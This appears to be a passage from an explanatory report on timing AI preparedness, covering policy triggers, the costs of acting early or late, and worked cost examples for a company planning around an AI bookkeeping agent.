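The right trigger for government action depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. They would fund research and training continuously, regardless of forecasts, because stopping and restarting is costly. They would base help for workers on job losses, wages and productivity.

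An acknowledged weakness of waiting for job losses is that retraining capacity and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. A ministry deciding which clerks to retrain could therefore build the courses and secure the legal powers now, but wait for evidence from workplaces before moving thousands of people.

### The cost of being early or late

Preparing too late is often a more visible mistake than preparing too early. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have no safeguards, people will be able to trace the harm to the failure to prepare. Governments that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities and expertise if powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2050, but these are useful anyway.

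The harms of preparing too early are harder to see. Sarma and colleagues argue that money spent on speculative risks is unavailable for present problems, that compliance costs favour large companies over new ones, and that nobody can count the research that rules discouraged. They also warn that the possibility of a catastrophe can justify almost any spending. They propose starting with measures that help in every scenario and stating openly which other measures depend on a particular date.

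An organisation with a narrower decision can compare the two costs directly. Suppose the company pays $5,000 for each month it is ready before the agent arrives, and loses $15,000 in savings for each month it is late. The total expected cost is lowest if it is ready on the date by which the chance of arrival is:

cost of a month early ÷ (cost of a month early + cost of a month late)

Here that is 5,000 / 20,000, or 25%. If the company sees a 25% chance that the agent will arrive by January 2028 and a 50% chance by July, it should be ready in January. If being early costs as much as being late, it should aim for July. The rule works only if costs grow steadily with time. That assumption is reasonable for idle software and a few trained reviewers, but not for a catastrophe or a law that is hard to repeal.

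Flexibility is sometimes worth more than a better forecast. Suppose a five-year bookkeeping contract starts in January 2027 and costs $100,000 a year. An agent could eventually do the work for $40,000 a year, and the supplier will add a right to leave after two years for an extra $5,000 a year.

If the agent is ready by January 2029, the company leaves and saves $180,000 over the remaining three years, less the $10,000 it paid for the option, for a net gain of $170,000. If the agent is late, the company loses $25,000. The option is therefore worth buying if the chance of an agent by January 2029 is above 25 / (170 + 25), or about 13%. That includes a planner who accepts the April or October 2028 date, and also one who gives those two dates a combined chance of 20% and the 2034 date a chance of 80%.
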